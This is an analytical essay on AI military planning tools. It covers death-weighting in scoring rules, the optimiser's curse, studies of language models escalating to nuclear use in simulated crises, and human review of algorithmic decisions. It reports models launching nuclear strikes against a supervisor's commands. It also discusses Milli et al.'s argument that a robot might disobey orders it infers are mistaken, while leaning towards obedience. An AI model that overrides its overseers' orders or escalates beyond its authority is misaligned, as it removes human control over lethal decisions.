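Sokota and colleagues claim that their methods suit strategic problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Their simulator handled millions of positions per second and reproduced the rules of Stratego exactly. Some parts of war can also be simulated fairly accurately. Engineers know how much fuel a truck burns and how far a jammer reaches, but they know much less about whether soldiers without fuel will surrender or walk into the town.

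The rules of a game also stay fixed, and programs can cope badly when they change. OpenAI Five, which played the computer game Dota 2, won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games. But Scharre reports that OpenAI's researchers had to adapt the program by hand whenever the publisher updated the game, for example by adding a character. In one match the audience chose a poor set of characters for the program, and it stuck to its usual tactics and played badly. Libratus also had gaps, which its makers repaired overnight while the human players slept. In war, an enemy won't give notice of a new jammer and may not pause long enough for programmers to adapt.

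The program that plays Generals.io learned only from whether it won or lost. The river example has no agreed score like that, because the result depends on w and on whether a government would rather have the brigade destroyed or negotiating. Even if someone gives the planner a new score, it may be slow to lose habits it learned from millions of games played for the old one.

How well a plan works also depends on the opponent. In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. A program can get close to that strategy by playing only against itself, which is why it can beat opponents it has never faced. The guarantee doesn't extend to situations with several parties or where both sides can gain. The brigade's commander and the officer might both prefer a surrender to a battle, and the townspeople have interests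 of their own. Scharre notes that programs for Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances, have to learn from human games because programs trained only against themselves don't play as people do.

The game results therefore apply better to parts of the stranding plan than to the decision to strand the brigade. A planner might well find an odd but effective sequence for the forty missions, or a place for the jammers that no officer would have chosen, and its simulator could be accurate enough for the result to hold. But the simulator can't reliably predict whether the brigade would then stop fighting, because that depends on how people respond.

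## Whether machine plans would cost fewer lives

A planner that is better than people at planning will produce plans with higher scores. Those plans will kill fewer people only if deaths lower the score by enough and the planner predicts deaths well. At the river, the scoring rule has so far taken away w points for every death, whoever died. Few armies would accept that. A more realistic rule gives each group its own weight:

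score = (value of the objective × chance of success) − a × (own deaths) − b × (enemy deaths) − c × (civilian deaths)

### Whose deaths count

The planner's forecasts of 60 and 25 deaths might break down like this (the figures are invented, like the others for the river):

| Plan | Own soldiers | Enemy soldiers | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the bridge | 1 | 47 | 12 | 60 |
| Strand the brigade | 5 | 16 | 4 | 25 |

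Stranding the brigade kills more of the army's own soldiers because they have to bring the jammers and drones within range. Stopping the crossing is again worth 100 points.

| Points per death (own, enemy, civilian) | Bombing scores | Stranding scores | Planner recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 66 | 70 | Stranding |
| 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 84.8 | 76.4 | Bombing |
| 2, 0.4, 0.4 | 64.4 | 62 | Bombing |
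| 0.4, 0, 2 | 65.6 | 70 | Stranding |

If the planner starts by weighting all deaths equally, the army can reverse its choice by giving enemy deaths no weight or by valuing its own soldiers five times as highly as everyone else. The second change doesn't reduce the weight given to anyone's life, but the planner still switches to the plan with 35 more deaths because that plan loses one of the army's soldiers instead of five.

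A machine planner could plausibly give enemy deaths no weight. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it does not require the same for harm to enemy soldiers who are still fighting. The planner could therefore choose the deadlier plan without breaking the law, and without the fear or anger that worries Arkin.

At a weight of 0.4 points per death, an objective worth 100 points offsets 250 deaths. An official who would type 0.4 into a settings page might hesitate to sign a statement that the river is worth 250 lives. Doubling the objective's value has the same effect on the ranking as halving all three weights, so a commander who can't change the weights can get much the same result by declaring the river vital.

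Somebody has to choose these weights, and each candidate has a drawback. The contractor's programmers will choose them if nobody else does, but they have no authority to decide what a river is worth. The commander has the authority and knows this river, but she could adjust the weights until the planner recommends what she already wanted. A government could fix them before the war, though it would have to put in writing how many foreign civilian deaths it would accept to save one of its own soldiers. It might instead set minimum weights that commanders could raise but not lower. It would also have to cap the value they could give an objective, because a high enough value would outweigh the minimums.

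The rule still leaves out people who die because an attack fails. Stranding the brigade fails 20 per cent of the time and bombing the bridge fails 10 per cent of the time. If a successful crossing leads to D further deaths, bombing results in 60 + 0.1D deaths on average and stranding results in 25 + 0.2D. Bombing therefore results in fewer deaths if D is above 350, so even an officer who cared only about the number of deaths might have to bomb the bridge. To know, she would need an estimate of D, which depends on the rest of the war and is probably harder to simulate than either attack.

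### More options and larger errors

The plan that scores best in a simulator tends to be one that the simulator has overrated. This problem, known as the optimiser's curse, also affects predictions of deaths.

Suppose that in a larger battle every candidate plan would kill 400 people. The errors in the simulator's estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, as before, but with a standard deviation of 100. Any one estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being at least 250 too low. The chance that at least one estimate is that far too low is 6 per cent among ten plans and about 85 per cent among 300. If one is, the planner will put that plan at the top of its list.

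| Number of plans | Average error in the lowest estimate | Deaths the commander expects | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 too low | 315 | 400 |
| 10 | 150 too low | 250 | 400 |
| 300 | 290 too low | 110 | 400 |

Human staffs often offer about three plans, while some tools in the Air Force's DASH trials offered about 300 per problem. If an army ran both sets through this simulator and compared the lowest death estimate from each, the machine would appear to save about 200 lives, even though every plan would kill the same number of people. So an army can't use predicted deaths to show that one planner saves more lives than another.

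Real plans do differ, so a longer list has some value. Suppose the true number of deaths also varies from plan to plan, with an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The best-looking of ten plans will then have a forecast of about 230 deaths and cause about 365. The best-looking of 300 will have a forecast of about 80 and cause about 335. The longer list therefore saves about 30 lives, though it appears to save about 150. The officer is right to choose from the longer list, but she may make a serious mistake if she uses the forecast to decide whether to attack at all, because she might accept 80 deaths for this objective but not 335.

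Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the estimates, or pulling each one towards the average. In this example, only a fifth of the variance among the estimates comes from real differences between plans (50² out of 50² + 100²), so the planner should keep only a fifth of each estimate's distance from 400. This raises the estimate of about 80 deaths to about 335, which is right on average.

If all the estimates are equally unreliable, shrinking them corrects the forecasts but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan is estimated to cause 340 deaths, with a standard error of 50, and an unfamiliar plan 250, with a standard error of 150. Shrinking changes the estimates to 370 for the familiar plan and 385 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar plan is the better choice. An officer who distrusts a strange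 plan with a very low casualty forecast may be roughly making this adjustment, though she may not discount the forecast by the right amount.

To shrink estimates properly, an army has to know how large their errors usually are, and it can learn that only by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

A second simulator also helps, as long as it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. If all the plans really kill 400 people, its estimate for the chosen plan will average 400, because the army didn't choose the plan by its score in that simulator. But if the army retests its top ten plans and takes the lowest of the new estimates, the forecast will again be about 150 deaths too low, and the army will need to test the winning plan once more.

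In a real planner, 300 versions of one plan would also share most of their mistakes, so the lowest estimate would be too low by less than 290 compared with the others. Shrinking the estimates wouldn't correct a mistake that all 300 share, such as leaving out a hospital.

### Language models in simulated crises

A planner built on a language model may have no explicit score, so researchers can't look up how much weight it gives a death and can only observe its choices. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several such models in charge of invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and that a few runs ended in nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory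 ones. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models that had similar results and found nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's commands.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts a crisis scenario between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

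The simulation that drew the most attention in 2026 came from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

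The King's paper reports that both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of the simulated games, and that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in the same percentage. The university's release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, puts the threats in its headline, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports the use of the weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* puts the count at 20 games out of 21. Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

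These figures may be slightly too high. Payne gives each option a number, hidden from the models, and he seems to count anything at 450 or above as nuclear use. Two of the options above that line, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities, so a model that made one of these threats without using a nuclear weapon might still count as having used one.

All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but the simulation's accident rule raised its action to the maximum. The rule gives each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more violent one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions why Payne included the rule and how he interpreted its effects. Accidents in his games can only make actions more violent, so some of the violence comes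 from the design.

The scoring matters more to whether machine plans would save lives. A side wins by gaining territory, and on each turn the side that takes the more escalatory action gains some. Combat weakens both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. In terms of the river formula, this scoring sets every weight on deaths to zero. The instructions also encourage escalation. One scenario includes the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and another includes an instruction to consider all options when the alternative is national annihilation. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing.

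GPT-5.2 tried to limit casualties anyway. In his summary, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne describes its restraint as often moral and says ruthless opponents always punished it. Without a deadline, the model lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in every game and won 75 per cent of them, though it still described one set of strikes as avoiding population centres. Payne suspects the restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a planner built on such a model would have a tendency to limit casualties that no army had chosen, and that tendency might weaken just when the army was losing.

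### What the simulations can show about a planner

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about nuclear crises between people. They argue that military wargames exist to study human judgment, and that a game between language models produces data only about language models. They don't find the escalation surprising, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model that has learned from this material may well have learned to escalate.

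Their objection is much weaker when the question is what a machine planner would do, because that question calls for data about language models. If they are right that the bias comes from the training text, it could also affect a machine's plan for the river. However, there is far more writing about conventional battles than about nuclear war, and some of it concerns restraint.

Other scenarios produce less alarming results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated runs of concrete cases, including an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. He required the model to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use mostly occurred when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it was usually limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, though he gives no rates. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises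 with people, but he had given the model material from wargames, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran by far the largest test. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). They recommended a nuclear strike, rather than a threat, less than 2 per cent of the time.

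Part of the gap between that and Payne's 95 per cent arises because he counts games, and an average game contained about 31 choices, any of which could be a nuclear strike. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, scoring and instructions, and from an opponent who hits back.

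For a planner, the inconsistency of the answers may be a bigger problem than their average. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues say this may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. An officer who asked such a model the same question about the river twice might get two different answers, and an army that bought a different model might in effect be buying different weights.

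Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues told the models how much a death should count, so their results show how language models behave without that instruction. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to counting lives, since it scores language models on simulated air strikes against civilian sites and sites with both civilian and military uses. But its harm scores ignore the time of day, population density and any warnings, and it presents them as a way to compare models, not to forecast casualties.

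A more useful experiment would give a model an explicit penalty for each death, vary the penalty, and count the simulated deaths, with officers playing the same scenarios for comparison. It could show whether the model applies the penalty consistently, including when a deadline is approaching. A planner that searches for the highest score would apply its weights consistently, but its plans could still be wrong if the simulator miscounts the dead.

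### Fewer deaths per attack, but more attacks

Real operations would be a better test than simulations, but we can't tell much about whether AI saved lives just from knowing that an army used it. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid targeting Nicolás Maduro, but not what the model did or how the raid would have gone without it. The published figures from the Air Force's trials cover speed and workable plans, not deaths.

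To measure the effect, an army would have to compare similar operations planned with and without the software. This is difficult if commanders use the software only for the hardest or easiest cases. Independent audits could at least show whether the chosen plans regularly led to more deaths than predicted, which would be a sign of the optimiser's curse.

A planner that reduced the deaths in each attack might not reduce the deaths in a war, because it could also make more attacks seem worthwhile. Suppose stopping a less important crossing is worth only 20 points, and each expected death subtracts 0.4 points. Bombing the bridge then scores 18 − 24, or −6, so the army leaves the brigade alone. A machine plan that strands the brigade with 25 expected deaths scores 16 − 10, or +6, so the army attacks and causes those deaths where it would otherwise have caused none.

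If every attack used to kill 60 people and now kills 25, total deaths rise once the army attacks more than 2.4 times as often. Economists see a similar pattern with fuel-efficient cars, whose owners tend to drive further. The extra driving usually cancels only part of the fuel saving, but this is weak evidence about war, where the number of attacks depends on politics and the enemy as well as on cost. Andreessen's prediction of lower death rates doesn't settle whether total deaths would fall either, since the rate per battle could fall while the number of battles rose.

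The effect would probably be strongest where a planner protects the army's own soldiers, because governments tend to give those deaths the most weight, and fear of them can keep a government from attacking. A plan that used drones in place of the five soldiers lost in stranding the brigade would be easier to approve, and a government might approve similar attacks at rivers it would otherwise have left alone. But extra attacks could also save lives by ending a war sooner. A planner that scored the whole campaign could in principle account for both effects, but it would have to predict how long the war would last.

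## Whether a human reviewer improves a machine's decisions

An officer who catches most of a machine planner's mistakes can still make its results worse if the planner makes few mistakes, or if the army has no good alternative to the plans she rejects.

### When review pays

We can work out when review helps by treating every plan as either good or bad. The machine's plan is good with probability p. The officer rejects bad plans at rate d (her catch rate) and good ones at rate f (her false rejection rate). When she rejects a plan, the army uses its staff's plan instead, which is good with probability h.

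The machine's plan is good and she accepts it with probability p(1 − f). She wrongly rejects a good plan with probability pf, and correctly rejects a bad one with probability (1 − p)d. After either kind of rejection, the staff's plan is good with probability h. Adding these up gives

chance of a good plan with review = p(1 − f) + h[pf + (1 − p)d]

Without review, the chance of a good plan is p. Suppose the reviewer rejects 80 per cent of bad plans and 10 per cent of good ones, and that 48 per cent of the staff's plans are good.

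| Share of machine plans that are good | Good plans without review | Good plans with review |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% |

The 97 per cent is the Air Force's figure for the best tool in DASH-3, and the 48 per cent is its figure for people in the same trial. The 70 per cent is for one company's tool in DASH-2. Neither trial tested human review, and the officer's two rates are invented, so the table shows how the numbers interact but doesn't predict how review would affect real Air Force plans.

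Rearranging the formula shows that review helps when

p/(1 − p) < (d/f) × h/(1 − h)

The left side is the odds that the machine's plan is good. On the right, d/f is how many times more likely the officer is to reject a bad plan than a good one, and h/(1 − h) is the odds that the staff's replacement is good. If an officer rejects plans at random, d equals f, and her review helps only if the staff's plans are good more often than the machine's. The officer in the table is eight times more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one, so her review helps as long as fewer than about 88 per cent of the machine's plans are good.

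If the planner is right 97 per cent of the time, the reviewer would have to be 35 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one for review to help. If she caught 80 per cent of the bad plans, she could wrongly reject only about 2 per cent of the good ones. But if 90 per cent of the staff's own plans were good, she would need to be only 3.6 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. An army can therefore make review more useful by keeping its staff good at planning, as well as by training reviewers. This is another reason to worry, as Talbert does, about staffs that stop drafting their own plans.

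The formula assumes that the staff do equally well whether or not the machine has failed. They may do worse when it has, since some problems are hard for both people and machines. If only 30 per cent of the staff's plans are good in those cases, review raises the 70 per cent planner's share of good plans to 74 per cent instead of 78.

Sometimes there is no other plan, and rejecting the machine's plan means doing nothing. Suppose a good plan does one unit of good compared with doing nothing, and a bad plan does k units of harm. Review then loses pf units by blocking good plans and saves (1 − p)dk units by blocking bad ones, so it pays when

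k > pf / [(1 − p)d]

For the planner that is right 97 per cent of the time, review improves the overall result once a bad plan does about four times as much harm as a good plan does good. If a bad plan does ten times as much, 100 plans produce a net 67 units of good without review and about 81 with it. For the planner that is right 70 per cent of the time, review helps once a bad plan does only about 0.3 times as much harm as a good plan does good. So a very reliable planner may still need a reviewer if its rare failures are disastrous, even though that reviewer will block about four good plans for every bad one.

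### Experiments in other fields

The formula would be easier to apply if we knew how well people judge a machine's work. Most of the evidence comes from civilian tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. The paper uses Hedges' g to put very different tasks on one scale, expressing differences in performance in standard deviations. A negative value means that the combination did worse.

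| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, for choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

The first row is somewhat encouraging for an army deciding whether to buy a planner. But if an army already has a planner better than its officers, the −0.54 is worrying, because it measures what was lost by involving people at all.

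In more than 95 per cent of the comparisons, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the officer at the river does. One set of experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Each review was either fake or real, so for every 100 reviews people must have overturned four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

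Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, d/f and h tend to rise together, and an officer who plans well is doubly useful as a reviewer. It would also mean that people are worst at reviewing the machine's decisions on the tasks where they most need its help.

Drafting a plan resembles the creation tasks in the last two rows of the table, and approving a finished plan resembles the decision tasks. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This is weak evidence for having officers and software write plans together instead of sending officers a finished plan to approve. In three experiments, people and AI worked on separate parts of a task, assigned in advance. The average gain was 0.22, which could also be due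 to chance.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. This weakens the case for improving review by having the planner display its uncertainty.

The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular headquarters would perform. Many participants were students or people doing small paid tasks online, and all the experiments predate current AI models. The experiments also exclude tasks that a person or a machine can't do alone, which may include much of campaign planning.

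*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites these results to argue that "human in the loop" often reassures people without telling them what the human does. The results don't support its inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, because the losses are relative to what the better machine would have achieved alone. In the table of good plans above, improving the planner from 70 to 97 per cent makes review harmful instead of helpful, but the share of good plans after review still rises from 78 to 93 per cent. Outcomes would get worse only if the reviewer's own performance fell enough to outweigh the improvement. Still, the paper is right that anyone who offers human review as a safeguard should say what effect it has and how they know.

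### Whether reviewers can learn

Participants in the typical experiment in the pool had little chance to get better at using the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the 74 papers had at least one condition in which participants saw the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants have no direct way to find out which kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

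| Conditions | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The pattern makes sense because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the AI is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and the interval for them includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

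They also acknowledge that feedback helps only when it is accurate and prompt, and Hill and Gerras pointed out that it seldom is in war. Exercises are a better place for the officer to learn, because the organisers can run both the plan she chose and the one she rejected. But she would be learning how the planner fails in a simulator, and it may fail differently in war.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

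Bail judges in some American courts do work similar to that of an officer reviewing a machine's plan. An algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge can overrule it. The decisions matter, the judges are professionals, and there are thousands of cases to study.

If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime or missed a court date after release. Similarly, if a reviewer rejected a military plan, nobody could observe how it would have turned out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem for judges using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city. Within a given shift, the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the outcomes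 of those cases helped the researchers estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

They then compared each of the 62 judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. A lenient judge will see more misconduct because she releases more people. Matching the release rates removes that effect, so the comparison measures only whether she picks the right people to release.

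The judges overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Around 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overruling it at random. So for most of these judges, d was no higher than f, and review could have helped only if their own decisions had been better than the algorithm's to begin with.

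The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm left out, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Both groups could see information that the algorithm didn't use, but only the better judges gained from it. Similarly, knowing about the hospital's generators helps the officer only if she gives that fact the right weight.

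The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the paper, reports that these judges released fewer defendants in unrelated cases after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. An officer who has just lost soldiers to a plan that went wrong might reject the next plan for equally poor reasons.

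Letting only the best reviewers overrule the machine would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could tell which judges were good, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. An army would find it harder still to identify its best reviewers of campaign plans, because few officers will ever review that many plans.

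Other studies of overrides have mostly found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite one in which hiring managers who often overruled a test made worse hires, and another in which most of doctors' departures from a guideline on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more, so overruling advice can reflect expertise as well as error.

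Making reviewers more accountable may not improve their judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed and the judges soon returned to their old habits. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent, and suggests that recommendations change what a judge risks by making a decision. An officer might likewise find it easier to defend a failed plan if the software had recommended it.

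### A court where the judge did better

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in each of 1,891 first arrests, and the judge then required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

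When the judge didn't see the algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30 per cent of cases. When the judge saw it, they differed in about 25 per cent, but the decisions became no more accurate. The algorithm alone would probably have done worse than the judge, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers didn't have enough data to calculate its exact error rate, so they calculated the lowest and highest it could have been. Across that whole range, its rate of unnecessary bail was higher than the judge's. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also too harsh.

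The two studies tested somewhat different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which also depended on its threshold for too much risk. An algorithm that ranked defendants well but used the wrong threshold could do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. The courts also used different algorithms and had different judges, so the difference in method may not fully explain the different results.

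In the river example, a planner might predict deaths and the chance of success very well and still recommend the wrong plan because somebody set w badly. The Angelova study suggests that most officers would not improve such a planner's predictions. The Dane County study does not rule out that an officer could improve the choice based on them, though correcting w might be simpler.

The result in Dane County also depended on how one weighs different mistakes. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crimes, the evidence clearly favoured the judge even if an unnecessary bail counted as only 0.35 times as bad as a crime. The algorithm was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

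*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there are large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to the advice. Neither study's result should therefore be treated as typical. Both studies also concern a single yes-or-no decision, which is much simpler than planning a campaign.

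### Radiologists who see the machine's answer

In the courts, it is hard to tell what a judge was thinking. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that allowed a closer look at decisions by controlling what participants saw. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They sometimes also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

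The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy slightly. More improvement was possible, because a statistical formula that combined each radiologist's reading with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them.

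The average combined gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently, and often correctly, ruled out a condition.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. They also gave it only about a quarter of the weight independent evidence should get. The officer at the river could make the first mistake if she and the planner had both studied the same satellite photograph of the fuel depot. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than she thought, and if the photograph was a week old, they would both be wrong.

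Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that for most patients either the AI or the radiologist should decide alone. Giving a radiologist access to the AI was rarely the best choice, though that would change if radiologists learned to combine the evidence properly. An army could likewise let the planner decide where it is confident and leave the rest to officers. But the army would need to know when the planner's confidence was justified, and the optimiser's curse makes that difficult.

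### Algorithm aversion

The second mistake resembles algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In the experiments that made the term well known, published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a person. These participants were less likely than the others to choose the algorithm, even if they had seen it beat the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's.

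This would make false rejections more common after a planner's first public failure, even if the planner still failed less often than the staff. But people can give a machine's advice too little weight without disliking it. Only 16 per cent of the radiologists who answered the final survey thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists may not have known how far to change their minds, in which case training would help more than reassurance.

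Hill and Blair's argument depends on the more specific claim that officers are especially likely to reject strange plans. The bail and X-ray studies don't test that claim, because even a surprising recommendation in them, such as to release a particular defendant, is for a familiar kind of action.

### When to obey an imperfect reviewer

So far the officer's rejection has been final, but a machine could instead treat it as evidence of what she wants and weigh it against other evidence. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of which don't serve her own preferences. The robot can obey each order, or it can act on the preferences it infers from all her orders so far. They proved that if the person is imperfect and the robot's model of her is right, a robot that infers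 her preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys.

In the river example, suppose the officer's earlier orders show that she would, on reflection, want to strand the brigade in 95 per cent of cases like this one. Under pressure, she orders the plan she really wants only 80 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, she would want stranding in 950 but mistakenly order bombing in 190 of them. She would want bombing in the other 50 and order it in 40 of those. So when she orders bombing, there is an 83 per cent chance (190 out of 230) that she really wants stranding, and a planner that disobeyed the order would usually be doing what she wanted.

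This depends on the present case being like the earlier ones. Suppose the depot supplies a hospital, the planner doesn't know it, and the officer would want bombing in half of all cases involving a hospital. In 1,000 such cases, she would order bombing correctly 400 times and mistakenly 100 times. Her order to bomb would be right 80 per cent of the time, but the planner would still calculate an 83 per cent chance that it was wrong.

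Milli and her colleagues found that a robot performs worse when its model of what the person cares about is wrong, and that a robot whose model leaves something out can do worse than one that simply obeys. They suggest watching for early disagreement, because a robot that has seen only a few orders has too little evidence to overrule anyone. If it would already disobey often, its model is probably missing something. They favour robots that sometimes question orders but lean towards obedience.

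The result confirms that a fallible person's veto can lead to a worse outcome by her own standards. But the officer's objection is most valuable when she has information the planner lacks, and in those cases the planner's own calculations can't show that it should heed her. A safer use of the same idea would be to have the planner prompt her to confirm any order it didn't predict and to supply information it lacks. This would take a few minutes and leave the decision with her.

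### Learning from strange moves

If officers reject good plans because the plans are unfamiliar, they may reject fewer as they get used to such plans. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and other researchers tested whether experts can learn a machine's unfamiliar ideas. They searched the neural network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, for patterns that guided its play but were rare in human games. They kept the patterns that another program could learn from examples, which suggested that people might be able to learn them too.

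Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas. After studying AlphaZero's choices in those positions, they tried new positions based on the same ideas, and all four did better than before. They learned mainly by seeing examples and working out for themselves what the moves had in common.

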